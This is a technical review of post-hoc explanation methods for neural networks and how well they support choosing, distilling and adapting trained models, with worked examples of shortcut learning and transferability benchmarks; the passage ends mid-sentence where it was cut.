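# Post-hoc explanation methods for model reuse, transfer and robustness assurance

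## What the methods produce and what they are asked to support

A post-hoc explanation is an account, computed after training, of the behaviour of a model that was not designed to be readable. Most of these models are neural networks, which combine simple arithmetic units and have so many learnt parameters that an engineer gains little from reading them. An explanation method takes such a network, usually with one input, and returns something smaller, such as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or a list of the training examples that pushed the model towards its answer. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* distinguishes transparency, which is an intrinsic property of a model, from explainability techniques, which come afterwards and take extra effort.

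People want explanations for many reasons. A bank may have to tell a customer why it refused a loan, and a doctor may want to know how far to trust a diagnosis. Engineers hope explanations will help them make a model more accurate, keep it reliable when conditions change, reuse it for another task, and defend all of this in a safety argument.

### Four properties of a trained model

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) surveys ways to produce evidence that machine learning is safe enough for its intended use. It lists four properties that engineers want a model to have at the end of training.

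A performant model does well on quantitative measures once it runs inside a system. These include accuracy, mean squared error and measures that take account of the system and its surroundings. A robust model keeps performing when the inputs at runtime differ from the training data, for example because a road has flooded or a sensor has failed. This is broader than the usual machine-learning sense, which concerns new data in general. A reusable model, or a reusable part of one, works in systems it was not originally intended for. For example, a network that recognises faces for an authentication system may contain features that also help to spot a tired operator. An interpretable model produces material that helps people analyse its output. The survey's example is a decision tree that engineers can use to produce a narrative of why a system handed control to a human.

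Ashmore and colleagues then match thirteen methods to these properties in a table, where a full star means support and a hollow star means partial support. Augmenting the training data gets two full stars, for performance and robustness. Post-hoc interpretability methods get one full star and no hollow ones, as in the 2019 preprint. The survey discusses the works cited in that row under interpretability, so the star is for that property, and the table does not show explanation methods supporting the other three, even partially.

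The survey's text claims more benefits than its table does. According to the text, interpretable models provide evidence for justifying results, finding and correcting errors, improving the model and understanding the domain in which it operates. Correcting errors and improving a model sound much like performance and robustness. Whether post-hoc methods should receive any of the other three stars is an empirical question.

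The survey by Ashmore and colleagues left open two problems that bear directly on using explanations to support model reuse. The first is how to ensure that an existing model is free of faults before reusing it, since a reused model can carry its failures into the new task. The second is how to infer the properties of a whole model from explanations of single cases. A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns the whole model. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) also use this distinction in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. Several local methods existed when the survey appeared, but Ashmore and colleagues found no systematic way to get from their results to a global claim. They concluded that without one, interpretability could not help engineers correct errors across a whole model.

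### The horse and the copyright tag

A classifier that recognises horses by a watermark shows why the step from local to global is hard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) reports that pictures of horses often carried a copyright mark, and the classifier relied on the mark instead of the animal. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Researchers also call a classifier that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

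Two numbers are enough to reproduce the problem. Let a₁ be 1 when a picture contains the shape of a horse and 0 when it does not. Let a₂ be 1 when the picture carries a copyright tag, and 0 otherwise. The last layer of the network computes a "horse" score

f = 2a₁ + 3a₂

and the system labels anything that scores 2 or more as a horse. The simplest attribution method, gradient times input, multiplies the value of each feature by the rate at which the score changes with that feature. (An attribution is a score for each input feature or internal unit that says how much it contributed to an output.) The rates here are 2 and 3 for every picture.

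| Picture | a₁ | a₂ | Score f | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged horse | 1 | 0 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Tagged horse | 1 | 1 | 5 | (2, 3) |
| Tagged cat | 0 | 1 | 3 | (0, 3) |
| Untagged cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

An engineer who inspects the explanation for the untagged horse sees (2, 0), meaning 2 from the horse's shape and 0 from the tag, so the model looks sound. But a tagged cat scores 3, more than the untagged horse. Moving the cut-off does not help, because any cut-off that accepts the untagged horse also accepts the tagged cat.

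The explanation of the untagged horse is perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes on that picture. The engineer is wrong to read it as a statement about other pictures.

A second problem, which McDermid and colleagues point out, is that these methods describe a model without justifying it. A feature carries a large weight because it produced accurate results in training, and by that standard the tag's 3 was correct. They also warn that presenting an explanation as more complete than it is creates unjustified trust. Showing a safety reviewer only the first row of the table would probably have that effect.

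### The main families of method

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they attribute a model's output to input features, training examples or internal components. Methods in all three groups use the same techniques. They change something and record the effect on the output, compute a gradient, or fit a linear model to the network's behaviour.

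For a feature xᵢ, gradient times input is

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient attribution takes one or a few passes through the network, whereas a method that removes features one at a time needs at least one run per feature. Its weakness is that it uses the gradient at a single point. For example, if a unit computes f = min(a, 1) and the input is a = 2, the unit is saturated and the score is 1. A small change in a doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is 0 and a is assigned no credit, even though it alone produced the score.

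Integrated gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input x′, often a blank image, to the actual input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For the saturating unit, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution to a is 2 × ½ = 1, the full score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the scores at the input and at the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. For the untagged horse, a baseline with neither horse nor tag gives (2, 0) again. A baseline with a tag but no horse gives (2, −3), which reveals the model's dependence on the tag.

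Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time, while keeping the total constant. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. A common variant adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. Zhang and colleagues report that this variant is mathematically equivalent to gradient times input for networks that have no bias terms and use rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged). Agreement between the two methods on such a network therefore does not independently confirm either one.

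LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, does not need the inside of the network at all. It switches parts of the input on and off, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + … + w_dz_d + b

Each zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the coefficient wᵢ is the attribution for part i. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. LIME has no tag to remove from the image of the untagged horse, so it cannot measure the effect a tag would have.

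SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperate. Features join the input one by one, and the attribution of feature i is the average change in output when it joins, over all possible orders of joining:

φᵢ = average of [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S is the set of features that joined before i. This captures interactions that the removal of single features misses. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions approximate. They also need a stand-in for the features that have not yet joined, and the answer depends on it. With zeros as the stand-in, the untagged horse gets (2, 0). With average values from a data set in which half of the pictures show horses and half carry tags, it gets (1, −1.5), and now the missing tag counts against the horse.

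Zhang and colleagues explain that eight well-known methods, including all the ones above except relevance propagation, amount to fitting a linear model around the input. The methods' results differ because they consider different neighbouring inputs and measure the fit differently. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same prediction without either containing a mistake.

Even a correct attribution map leaves interpretation to the reader. In an example from Longo and colleagues, a classifier labels a 20-year-old "young adult" and the map highlights the teeth, but it does not show whether the cue was the whiteness of the teeth or the smile.

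Concept directions address that gap. An engineer collects examples of a concept, such as pictures with copyright tags, and a set of pictures without it. A linear classifier then separates the two sets by the activations they cause in some layer. The direction v perpendicular to the boundary stands for the concept, and the model's sensitivity to it at activations h is

s = ∇f(h) · v

In the horse model, the tag's direction is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is 3 on every picture, including the untagged horse, which would expose the shortcut immediately. But somebody must first suspect tags and collect examples of them. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations using a few features from a large dictionary, produces candidate features without this step.

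The last family traces an output back to the training data. The direct way to measure the influence of a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and compare, which is far too slow to do for every example. Influence functions approximate the result:

ψⱼ = ∇L(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xⱼ)

L is the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive score means that example j reduced the error on the test case. For the tagged cat, an engineer would expect photographs of tagged horses to have strongly negative scores, which would help identify the data that need fixing. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point. This is generally not true of deep networks, and calculating H for large models takes a lot of computation.

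### Reusing a model under changed conditions

Training a complex model can take weeks of computation on many processors, so engineers often adapt an already trained model, called the source model, to a target task. The source model's transferability is how well it performs on that task after adaptation. The adaptation takes one of three common forms.

Engineers can freeze most of a trained network and train only new final layers. Ashmore and colleagues describe this for convolutional networks, the standard design for images: the early layers extract features such as eyes and noses, and the final layers use them to produce the output, so a face network needs only new final layers for a related task. Engineers can also fine-tune a network by starting from its old parameters and continuing to train on the new data. In distillation, they train a separate, usually smaller network to reproduce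 the source model's outputs without copying its weights.

In the horse model, the shortcut can survive each kind of reuse. With frozen features, a₂ still detects tags, and the new last layer will use it if tags predict the new labels. Fine-tuning changes the weight on a₂ in proportion to a₂, which is zero for every untagged picture. A target data set without tags therefore leaves the weight at 3, unless the training procedure also shrinks weights in general. In distillation, if some of the pictures have tags, the student is trained to match wrong scores, such as the 3 for a tagged cat.

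Whether any of this does harm depends on the distribution shift, the difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Statisticians classify shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right label for a given input does not, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. Under label shift, classes become more or less common but each class looks the same, as with a disease during an epidemic. Under concept shift, the right label for a given input changes. Two harder cases fall outside this scheme: inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data, and adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause an error, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice.

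If tagged cats become common, this is covariate shift with respect to the whole picture, because a cat is still a cat with or without a tag. But it acts like concept shift for a model that relies on the tag, because the tag no longer means "horse". Average test accuracy may barely change. If a test set of 1,000 pictures includes 10 tagged cats and the model misclassifies only those, its accuracy is 99%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero.

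## Choosing which model to reuse by comparing explanations

An engineer who wants to reuse an image classification model can choose from more than 15,000 on the public repository Hugging Face alone, according to *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025). Fine-tuning every candidate on the target task would show which is best, but takes too much computation. Picking one blindly is risky, because a badly matched source model can end up less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Researchers therefore look for a score that is quick to compute and predicts how the candidates would rank after fine-tuning. One proposal computes that score from attribution maps.

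### Measuring the distance between two models

Song, Chen and colleagues (2019) assume in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* that two networks that rely on the same regions of an image have probably learnt related features, so one should transfer well to the other's task. Their method has three steps and needs no labels.

It begins by running about 1,000 probe images through every candidate model. The images need not come from any model's training data.

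Next, the method computes one attribution map per image and model. Song and colleagues treat each network as an encoder, which compresses the image into features, followed by a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. Reuse mostly concerns the encoder, so they attribute its output instead of the final answer. An encoder with D output features yields D maps for one image, and the method averages them:

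A = (1/D) · Σₖ Aᵏ

They tried gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and plain saliency, which is the absolute value of the gradient.

Finally, the method compares two models image by image. With N probe images, the distance between models i and j is

d(mᵢ, mⱼ) = N / Σₖ cos(Aₖⁱ, Aₖʲ)

The cosine of two maps is 1 when credit is split in the same proportions in both, and 0 when no region gets credit in both. For example, if there is one probe image with two regions and the maps are (2, 0) and (1, 1), their dot product is 2 and their lengths are 2 and √2, so the cosine is 0.71 and the distance is 1.41.

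Two models that both rely on the copyright tag from the horse example could have maps (0, 3) and (0, 1). The cosine is 1 and the distance is 1, the smallest possible, yet both models misclassify images of cats that carry the tag. Similar maps are therefore evidence that two models use the same features, but not that those features are valid.

The choice of probe images also matters when comparing the flawed model f = 2a₁ + 3a₂ with a sound model f = 2a₁. On an untagged horse both maps are (2, 0), so the distance is again 1, and the method can't tell the models apart using a probe set without tags. Adding a tagged horse gives the maps (2, 3) and (2, 0), with a cosine of 0.55, and the distance over the two images rises to 1.29.

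### The test against taskonomy

Song and colleagues checked their distances against measurements of transfer performance from Taskonomy, a 2018 project by Zamir and colleagues. Taskonomy trained networks for more than 20 vision tasks, such as estimating depth or finding edges, then trained transfers between pairs of tasks and recorded how well each one did. The computation required grows with the square of the number of tasks, and it took thousands of GPU hours. Computing attribution-based distances for 20 of the same networks took about 20 hours on one GPU.

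For each target task, Song and colleagues counted taskonomy's five best sources as correct answers. With relevance propagation and probe images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, about 85% of the method's top three suggestions were among those five. A random pick from the 19 candidates would be correct about 26% of the time. Saliency did worse than the other two attribution methods. Surprisingly, COCO photographs worked better as probes than taskonomy's own images. Song and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the COCO photographs' richer textures.

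This is a good result for a method without labels, but the measure is lenient because it doesn't penalize a method for ranking the fifth-best source first. Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020) object in *Duality Diagram Similarity* that counting hits in the top few ignores the order within that group and everything outside it.

Song and colleagues also report two correlations between the attribution-based similarities and those from SVCCA, a method that compares the networks' internal features directly. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 0.939. Spearman's, which uses only their order, is 0.660. Neither correlation measures agreement with transfer results.

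A few extreme values can produce a gap like this. Suppose one measure gives four candidate models similarities of 0.95, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, and the other gives 0.95, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22. The Pearson correlation is 0.999 because both measures separate the first model from the rest. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2 because they rank the other three in reverse order. Choosing a model is a ranking problem, so 0.660 is the more relevant number, and with a correlation at that level the two measures can still often disagree about close candidates.

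The distance is also the same from A to B as from B to A, although transfer often works better in one direction. Song and colleagues reply that only relative distances matter, and that B can be A's nearest neighbour while B's own nearest neighbour is C. The rankings can therefore differ by direction, but the method still cannot represent a pair of tasks where one network's features contain everything the other needs but not vice versa.

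A more practical difficulty is that the method compares two trained models, so the engineer must already have one for the target task. A rough model trained on a small amount of target data might be enough, but the Taskonomy experiment doesn't test this because it used fully trained networks for both the source and target tasks.

### Adding relations between inputs

The same group (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the method a year later in *DEPARA*. They argue that a good source model's features must contain enough information for the target task and be usable for that task without much retraining. Attribution maps are meant to measure the information, and the way a model arranges the probe images relative to one another is meant to indicate ease of use.

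The result is a graph for each model. Every probe image is a node, described by its attribution map. Every pair of images has an edge, whose value is the cosine similarity of their features in that model. The similarity of two models is

s = s(nodes) + λ · s(edges)

where s(nodes) is the average cosine between attribution maps, s(edges) is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of edge values, and λ sets the balance.

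DEPARA also attributes the squared length of the whole feature vector instead of averaging attributions over features. When attributions are signed, averaging can cancel them out. For example, if one feature equals an input a and another equals −a, their gradient-times-input scores sum to zero, and the average map shows no dependence on a. The squared length is 2a², which gives an attribution of 4a².

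The experiments measure the contributions of the maps and the edges separately. They also include representational similarity analysis (RSA), an earlier method that compares how two networks arrange images and uses no explanations. The table gives the share of each method's top five suggestions that were among taskonomy's five best, averaged over 17 tasks.

| Probe images | Attribution maps only | Edges only | Both (DEPARA) | RSA |
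|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskonomy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Indoor scenes | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| COCO | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Attribution maps alone do worse than RSA on two of the three probe sets. On the third, COCO, they do clearly better and account for most of DEPARA's lead over RSA. When only the first suggestion counts, the maps alone never beat RSA. The full DEPARA method matches or beats RSA throughout, but Song and colleagues tuned its λ on a sample of the networks, an advantage RSA did not have. The maps therefore seem to add something, but how much depends heavily on the probe images.

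A second experiment used DEPARA to decide how many layers of a network to keep. The target task was to recognise 12 kinds of object in photographs, with only 1% of the labelled data. One source network had trained on synthetic images of the same 12 kinds, and the other on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. For each layer, the researchers froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest.

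DEPARA gave its highest score to layer 17 of the ImageNet network, which was also the best choice, with 74.33% accuracy compared with 32.27% for training from scratch. The edges were mostly responsible for this result and had ten times the weight of the attribution maps in this setting. Attribution similarity alone was highest at the first and third layers of the synthetic-image network, where transfer reached only 30.58% and 35.49%. An engineer who relied on the maps alone could have chosen a layer that performed worse than training from scratch.

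In the same year, Dwivedi and colleagues compared their own method directly with the 2019 method. On 17 Taskonomy tasks, they measured the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual rankings, which takes the whole order into account. Their method normalises the features of two networks and compares the distances between images in each feature space, without using attributions. It reached a correlation of 0.86 in under two minutes of computation, and they reported an improvement of about 10% over earlier methods, including the attribution-based one. Some of that improvement may come from tuning, since they chose the best of many variants on this benchmark.

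### Scores that need no explanation

Most later work on the problem instead uses a score that directly measures how well a candidate's outputs or features fit the target labels. This requires some labelled target data but no trained target model. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) divides such estimators into those that need the source data and those that need only the source model. Engineers rarely have the source data for a downloaded model, so the source-free kind is usually more practical.

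*LEEP* (2020) introduced one of the standard scores, the log expected empirical prediction. It runs the source classifier on the target images and records the probability θ(x)_z that the classifier gives to each of its old labels z. From these it estimates P̂(y | z), how often each new label y goes with each old one. The score is the average log-probability that this two-stage predictor gives to the correct labels:

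LEEP = (1/n) · Σᵢ log Σ_z P̂(yᵢ | z) · θ(xᵢ)_z

Suppose the new task is to separate zebras from cows, and in the target data every zebra picture carries a copyright tag and no cow picture does. The flawed horse model will classify every zebra as a horse because of the tag. If it does so with certainty, "horse" predicts "zebra" perfectly and LEEP is log 1 = 0, its maximum. A model whose outputs were unrelated to the new labels would score log ½ = −0.69. The model therefore scores well because it relies on the tag, and the engineer can't see that from the LEEP score as they might from an attribution map.

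The formula can also be applied to other kinds of output. *Transfer Risk Map* (2025) uses it on each pixel separately when the task is to outline structures in medical scans.

LogME drops the old labels and uses the features F that the encoder produces for the target images. It models the target labels y as a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, and computes the evidence

p(y | F) = ∫ p(y | F, w) · p(w) dw

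which averages the fit over all possible weights w. A single best set of weights could fit a small data set by luck, and the averaging guards against this. More recent scores measure how well the classes separate in feature space, or how close the features already are to the tight clusters that fine-tuning tends to produce.

Benchmarks for these scores mostly share one design. Researchers fine-tune every candidate on the target data with a search over training settings, rank the results by accuracy, and compare this ranking with the predicted one. The usual measure is Kendall's τ:

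τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A value of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most papers use a weighted version in which mistakes near the top count for more.

Results vary greatly with the set-up. *Feature Space Perturbation* (Khoba, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.542 for LogME over 11 data sets, ranging from 0.147 on pictures of flowers to 0.852 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday objects. Blurring the boundaries between classes before scoring raises the average to 0.698. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) changed the data that the source models had trained on. The average for ETran, a leading score, fell from 0.562 with ImageNet models to 0.143 with models trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.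 An engineer choosing among specialised models is closer to the CIFAR-100 case.

How well a transferability metric works also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025), in *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, tested 15 models on surgical videos. LogME reached 0.835 on one data set. Removing the three best models lowered this to 0.24, and also removing the three worst lowered it to −0.07. Much of the original result came from separating very good models from very bad ones, which is little help when choosing from a shortlist of decent candidates.

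*MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) ranks candidate models without running them. It learns from 1.62 million published evaluation results, covering 47,000 models, and predicts a ranking from descriptions of the models and the new data set. On eight vision data sets it averaged 0.369, compared with 0.229 for LogME, 0.201 for asking GPT-5 for a recommendation, and 0.152 for LEEP. Adding features from running the candidates on the target data raised its average to 0.609.

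None of these four benchmarks includes a score based on attribution maps. There seems to be no recent direct comparison, so the comparisons from 2020 are still the best evidence, and they come from one family of vision networks. Adding attribution-based scores to a current benchmark would not be hard.

All four benchmarks also treat accuracy on the target data set as the ground truth to predict. If that data set contains a shortcut, a model that exploits it counts as a good choice.

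### People choosing between two classifiers

*"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, includes an experiment in which the wrong model has the higher test accuracy. The researchers trained two classifiers to tell messages in a Christian newsgroup from messages in an atheist one. The messages contain headers and authors' names that predict the label only within these newsgroups. The researchers trained one classifier on the original text and the other on text from which they had removed such features by hand.

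The original classifier was more accurate than the other on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%), but less accurate on a new set of 819 web pages per class (57.3% against 69.0%).

The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six documents, with up to six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers varied the choice of documents and the explanation method, which was either LIME or a greedy method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. Each condition had 100 participants.

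| Documents | Greedy explanations | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68% | 75% |
| Chosen to cover the important words | 80% | 89% |

The percentages are the shares of participants who chose the better classifier. All four are above the 50% expected from guessing. The choice of documents made a difference of 12 to 14 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for the choice of explanation method. Participants learned more about the whole model from six well-chosen local explanations than from six random ones, which is relevant to the gap between local and global explanations.

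In a second experiment, participants tried to improve the worse classifier. Each saw explanations for ten documents and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. Ten people took part in the first round. Each resulting classifier went to five more people in the second round, and the same step in the third round produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants never saw those pages. A full sequence of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work. Showing documents that covered the important words again worked better than showing random ones.

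These results are encouraging, but the task was easy for the participants. Anybody can see from a list of six words that a name or a header word is irrelevant to whether a text is Christian or atheist. The researchers had also removed exactly these features from the better classifier. Choosing between two image models, where the explanation is a patch of colour on a photograph, is probably harder.

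Selvaraju and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in *Grad-CAM*, which introduced a method for producing heat maps from the last convolutional layer of an image network. They asked 54 workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, using only images that both had classified correctly. From the explanations alone, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable. But VGG-16 was also more accurate on ordinary test data, so an engineer could have made the same choice from the accuracy figures. The newsgroup experiment is more useful for model reuse because there the worse model had the higher accuracy.

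## Using explanations to train, distil and adapt models

In the newsgroup experiment, people read a classifier's explanations and decided which words it should stop using. Other methods use explanations without a human reader, either as a target when training a model or as an extra input to it.

There is reason to doubt that using explanations can improve a model, because an attribution map is computed from a model and an input and so holds no information that those two lack. If accuracy still rises, the map may have come from a better model, or labels may have been used to compute it. The map may also present existing information in a form that is easier to learn from, or the procedure may just act as regularisation, stopping the network from fitting its training data too closely.

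*Beyond Explaining* (Weber et al., 2022) surveys these methods and sorts them by what the explanation changes. *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers using XAI methods* (Apicella, Giugliano et al., 2024) gives the categories as data, intermediate features, loss and model. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) also lists the gradient, which training uses to update the parameters. Much of the work on the loss penalises attributions to features an engineer already knows are shortcuts. A loss can also use explanations when nobody has identified a shortcut, provided there is a second model to learn from.

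### Matching a teacher's explanations

Plain distillation trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, added a term that trains the student to concentrate on the same parts of the image. A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of activations Aᵢ, and attention transfer collapses them into one map:

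Q = Σᵢ |Aᵢ|²

The student's loss is then

L = L_CE + (β/2) · Σⱼ ‖ Q_Sʲ/‖Q_Sʲ‖ − Q_Tʲ/‖Q_Tʲ‖ ‖

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, j runs over pairs of student and teacher layers, and β sets the balance. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern counts. The map shows where a layer is active, which need not be where the answer comes from, so it is an explanation only in a loose sense. A second version compares gradients of the loss with respect to the input, J_S and J_T, and is closer to a real attribution:

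L = L_CE + (β/2) · ‖J_S − J_T‖

On CIFAR-10, the activation version lowered the student's error by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points in four student-teacher pairings. Plain distillation did better than the activation version in two pairings and worse in the other two. Combining the two methods did better than distillation alone in three pairings.

A smaller experiment on the same data also tried two penalties that involve no teacher.

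| Added to the student's training | Teacher | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 13.5% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | No | 12.5% |
| Gradient-based attention transfer | Yes | 12.1% |
| Plain distillation | Yes | 12.1% |
| Penalty on gradients that change when the image is mirrored | No | 11.8% |
| Activation-based attention transfer | Yes | 11.2% |

Gradient-based transfer reduced the error by 1.4 points, but keeping gradients small reduced it by 1.0 on its own, and the mirror penalty did better than both. Most of the benefit of matching gradients therefore seems to come from regularisation. But these are single runs, and the best entry used a differently trained teacher, so the small differences mean little.

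Attention transfer also helped a little with fine-tuning. Zagoruyko and Komodakis adapted ImageNet networks to bird species and to indoor scenes, with a larger fine-tuned network as the teacher. On one task, attention transfer matched plain distillation, and on the other it beat it by one point. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which task was which.)

On ImageNet itself, Zagoruyko and Komodakis reported a gain of 1.1 points from attention transfer. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) repeated this with the same two architectures and a newer training set-up, and got 69.7% accuracy with attention transfer and 69.8% without it. With only 50 training images per class, attention transfer raised accuracy from 23.3% to 38.3%, but plain distillation reached 49.8%.

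### What matching gradients amounts to

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that matching Jacobians (the gradients of every output with respect to every input) is nearly the same as distilling on noisy inputs.

Let d(x) = T(x) − S(x) be the gap between the teacher's output and the student's. Add a little random noise ξ to the input, with mean 0 and variance σ². The gap at the noisy input is about d(x) + ξ · d′(x). When we square this and average over the noise, the cross term disappears because ξ has mean 0, and what remains is

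average of d(x + ξ)² ≈ d(x)² + σ² · d′(x)²

The first term is plain distillation with a squared loss. The second penalises any difference between the two gradients. The approximation holds for small noise and is exact for ReLU networks as long as the noise keeps the input within one linear piece.

So a student that matches the teacher's gradients learns roughly what it would learn from the teacher's outputs on many slightly altered copies of each image. The gradient is a compact way to give the student this extra information from the teacher. Gradients should therefore help most when real images are scarce, and Srinivas and Fleuret found this on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of a small student in percent.

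| Training images per class | 5 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 13.9 | 37.6 | 44.9 | 54.3 |
| Labels and teacher's outputs | 27.0 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| Labels, teacher's outputs and gradients | 33.4 | 49.5 | 52.4 | 54.6 |

With five images per class, the gradients add 6.4 points to plain distillation. With the full data set they cost 2.1 points.

The benefit was much smaller when the task changed. Srinivas and Fleuret used an ImageNet teacher to train a student with a different architecture to recognise 67 kinds of indoor scene. Adding gradients to attention transfer raised accuracy from 16.5% to 18.0% with five images per class, and from 67.2% to 67.3% with all the data. A student that started from its own ImageNet weights, with no teacher, reached 25.9% and 71.4%. If engineers can get pre-trained weights for the architecture they want, ordinary fine-tuning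 seems much better.

The same paper reports greater robustness to noise, but that experiment had no teacher either; it penalised the size of a network's own gradients. Under the heaviest noise, the strongest penalty raised accuracy from 17.7% to 45.0%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.4 points. This is good evidence for the penalty as a regulariser, but it doesn't show that a student inherits robustness from a teacher's explanations.

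### Explanation-enhanced distillation

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues matched Grad-CAM heat maps instead of raw gradients. Their loss is

L = L_KD + λ · [1 − cos(E_T, E_S)]

L_KD is the plain distillation loss. E_T and E_S are the teacher's and student's heat maps for the teacher's predicted class, and λ sets the balance. The method needs no human annotation, and because it doesn't require matching layers, the two networks can have different architectures.

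The results on ImageNet follow the pattern from CIFAR-100. With 50 images per class, about 4% of the data, accuracy rose from 49.8% with plain distillation to 54.9%. With 200 images per class it rose from 63.1% to 64.1%, and with all the data it stayed at 71.8%. The share of images on which student and teacher gave the same answer also rose most with 50 images per class, from 55.5% to 61.7%.

The gain does not seem to come from running the teacher repeatedly. In one experiment the researchers computed the teacher's outputs and maps only once per image, then cropped and flipped the stored maps along with the images. Matching the maps still raised accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7% with 50 images per class. This experiment used B-cos networks, whose design makes them easier to explain, so the maps were not strictly post-hoc.

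*Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation* (Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also reports that students do substantially better when the teacher supplies explanations over groups of features than they do with plain distillation.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested behaviour under distribution shift, which matters more for reliability. In their Waterbirds training pictures, water birds appear on water and land birds on land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. They distilled a teacher that earlier work had trained to base its predictions on the bird, using these biased pictures, and then tested the students on water birds on land and land birds on water.

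| Student architecture | Plain distillation | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% |

The gains are large, at 10 to 14 points for every architecture. But there are only two classes, so random guessing would score 50%. The predictions of all four students still mostly follow the background, which an engineer who saw only the improvement could easily miss.

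The teacher's errors were part of the problem. The ConvNeXt student from plain distillation was right on 20.5% of these pictures and agreed with the teacher on 55.5%. Both were right on at most 20.5%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 35%. The teacher's accuracy on these pictures was therefore at most 65%, despite its special training. Matching explanations passes on whatever the teacher relies on, including the background when the teacher uses it.

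Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that longer training and mixup, which blends pairs of training images, also made students agree with the teacher considerably more. They take this as support for the view that plain distillation could be enough if it ran for long enough. Matching explanations may then mainly be a faster way to get the same student, which is still useful when data or time are short.

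### Adapting with a few examples

In few-shot classification, a model sorts pictures into new classes after seeing one or five examples of each. The cross-domain version is harder because the new classes also come from a different kind of data. In *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) trained on everyday ImageNet photographs and tested on birds, cars, places and plants.

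Their method changes the intermediate features, with no teacher involved. At each training step, the model makes a prediction p, and layer-wise relevance propagation assigns a relevance R to each feature that enters the final classifier. The method divides these by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1, and multiplies each feature by

w = 1 + R

For example, relevances of 4, 0 and −2 become 1, 0 and −0.5, and the weights are 2, 1 and 0.5. The reweighted features go through the classifier again and give a second prediction p′. Training minimises

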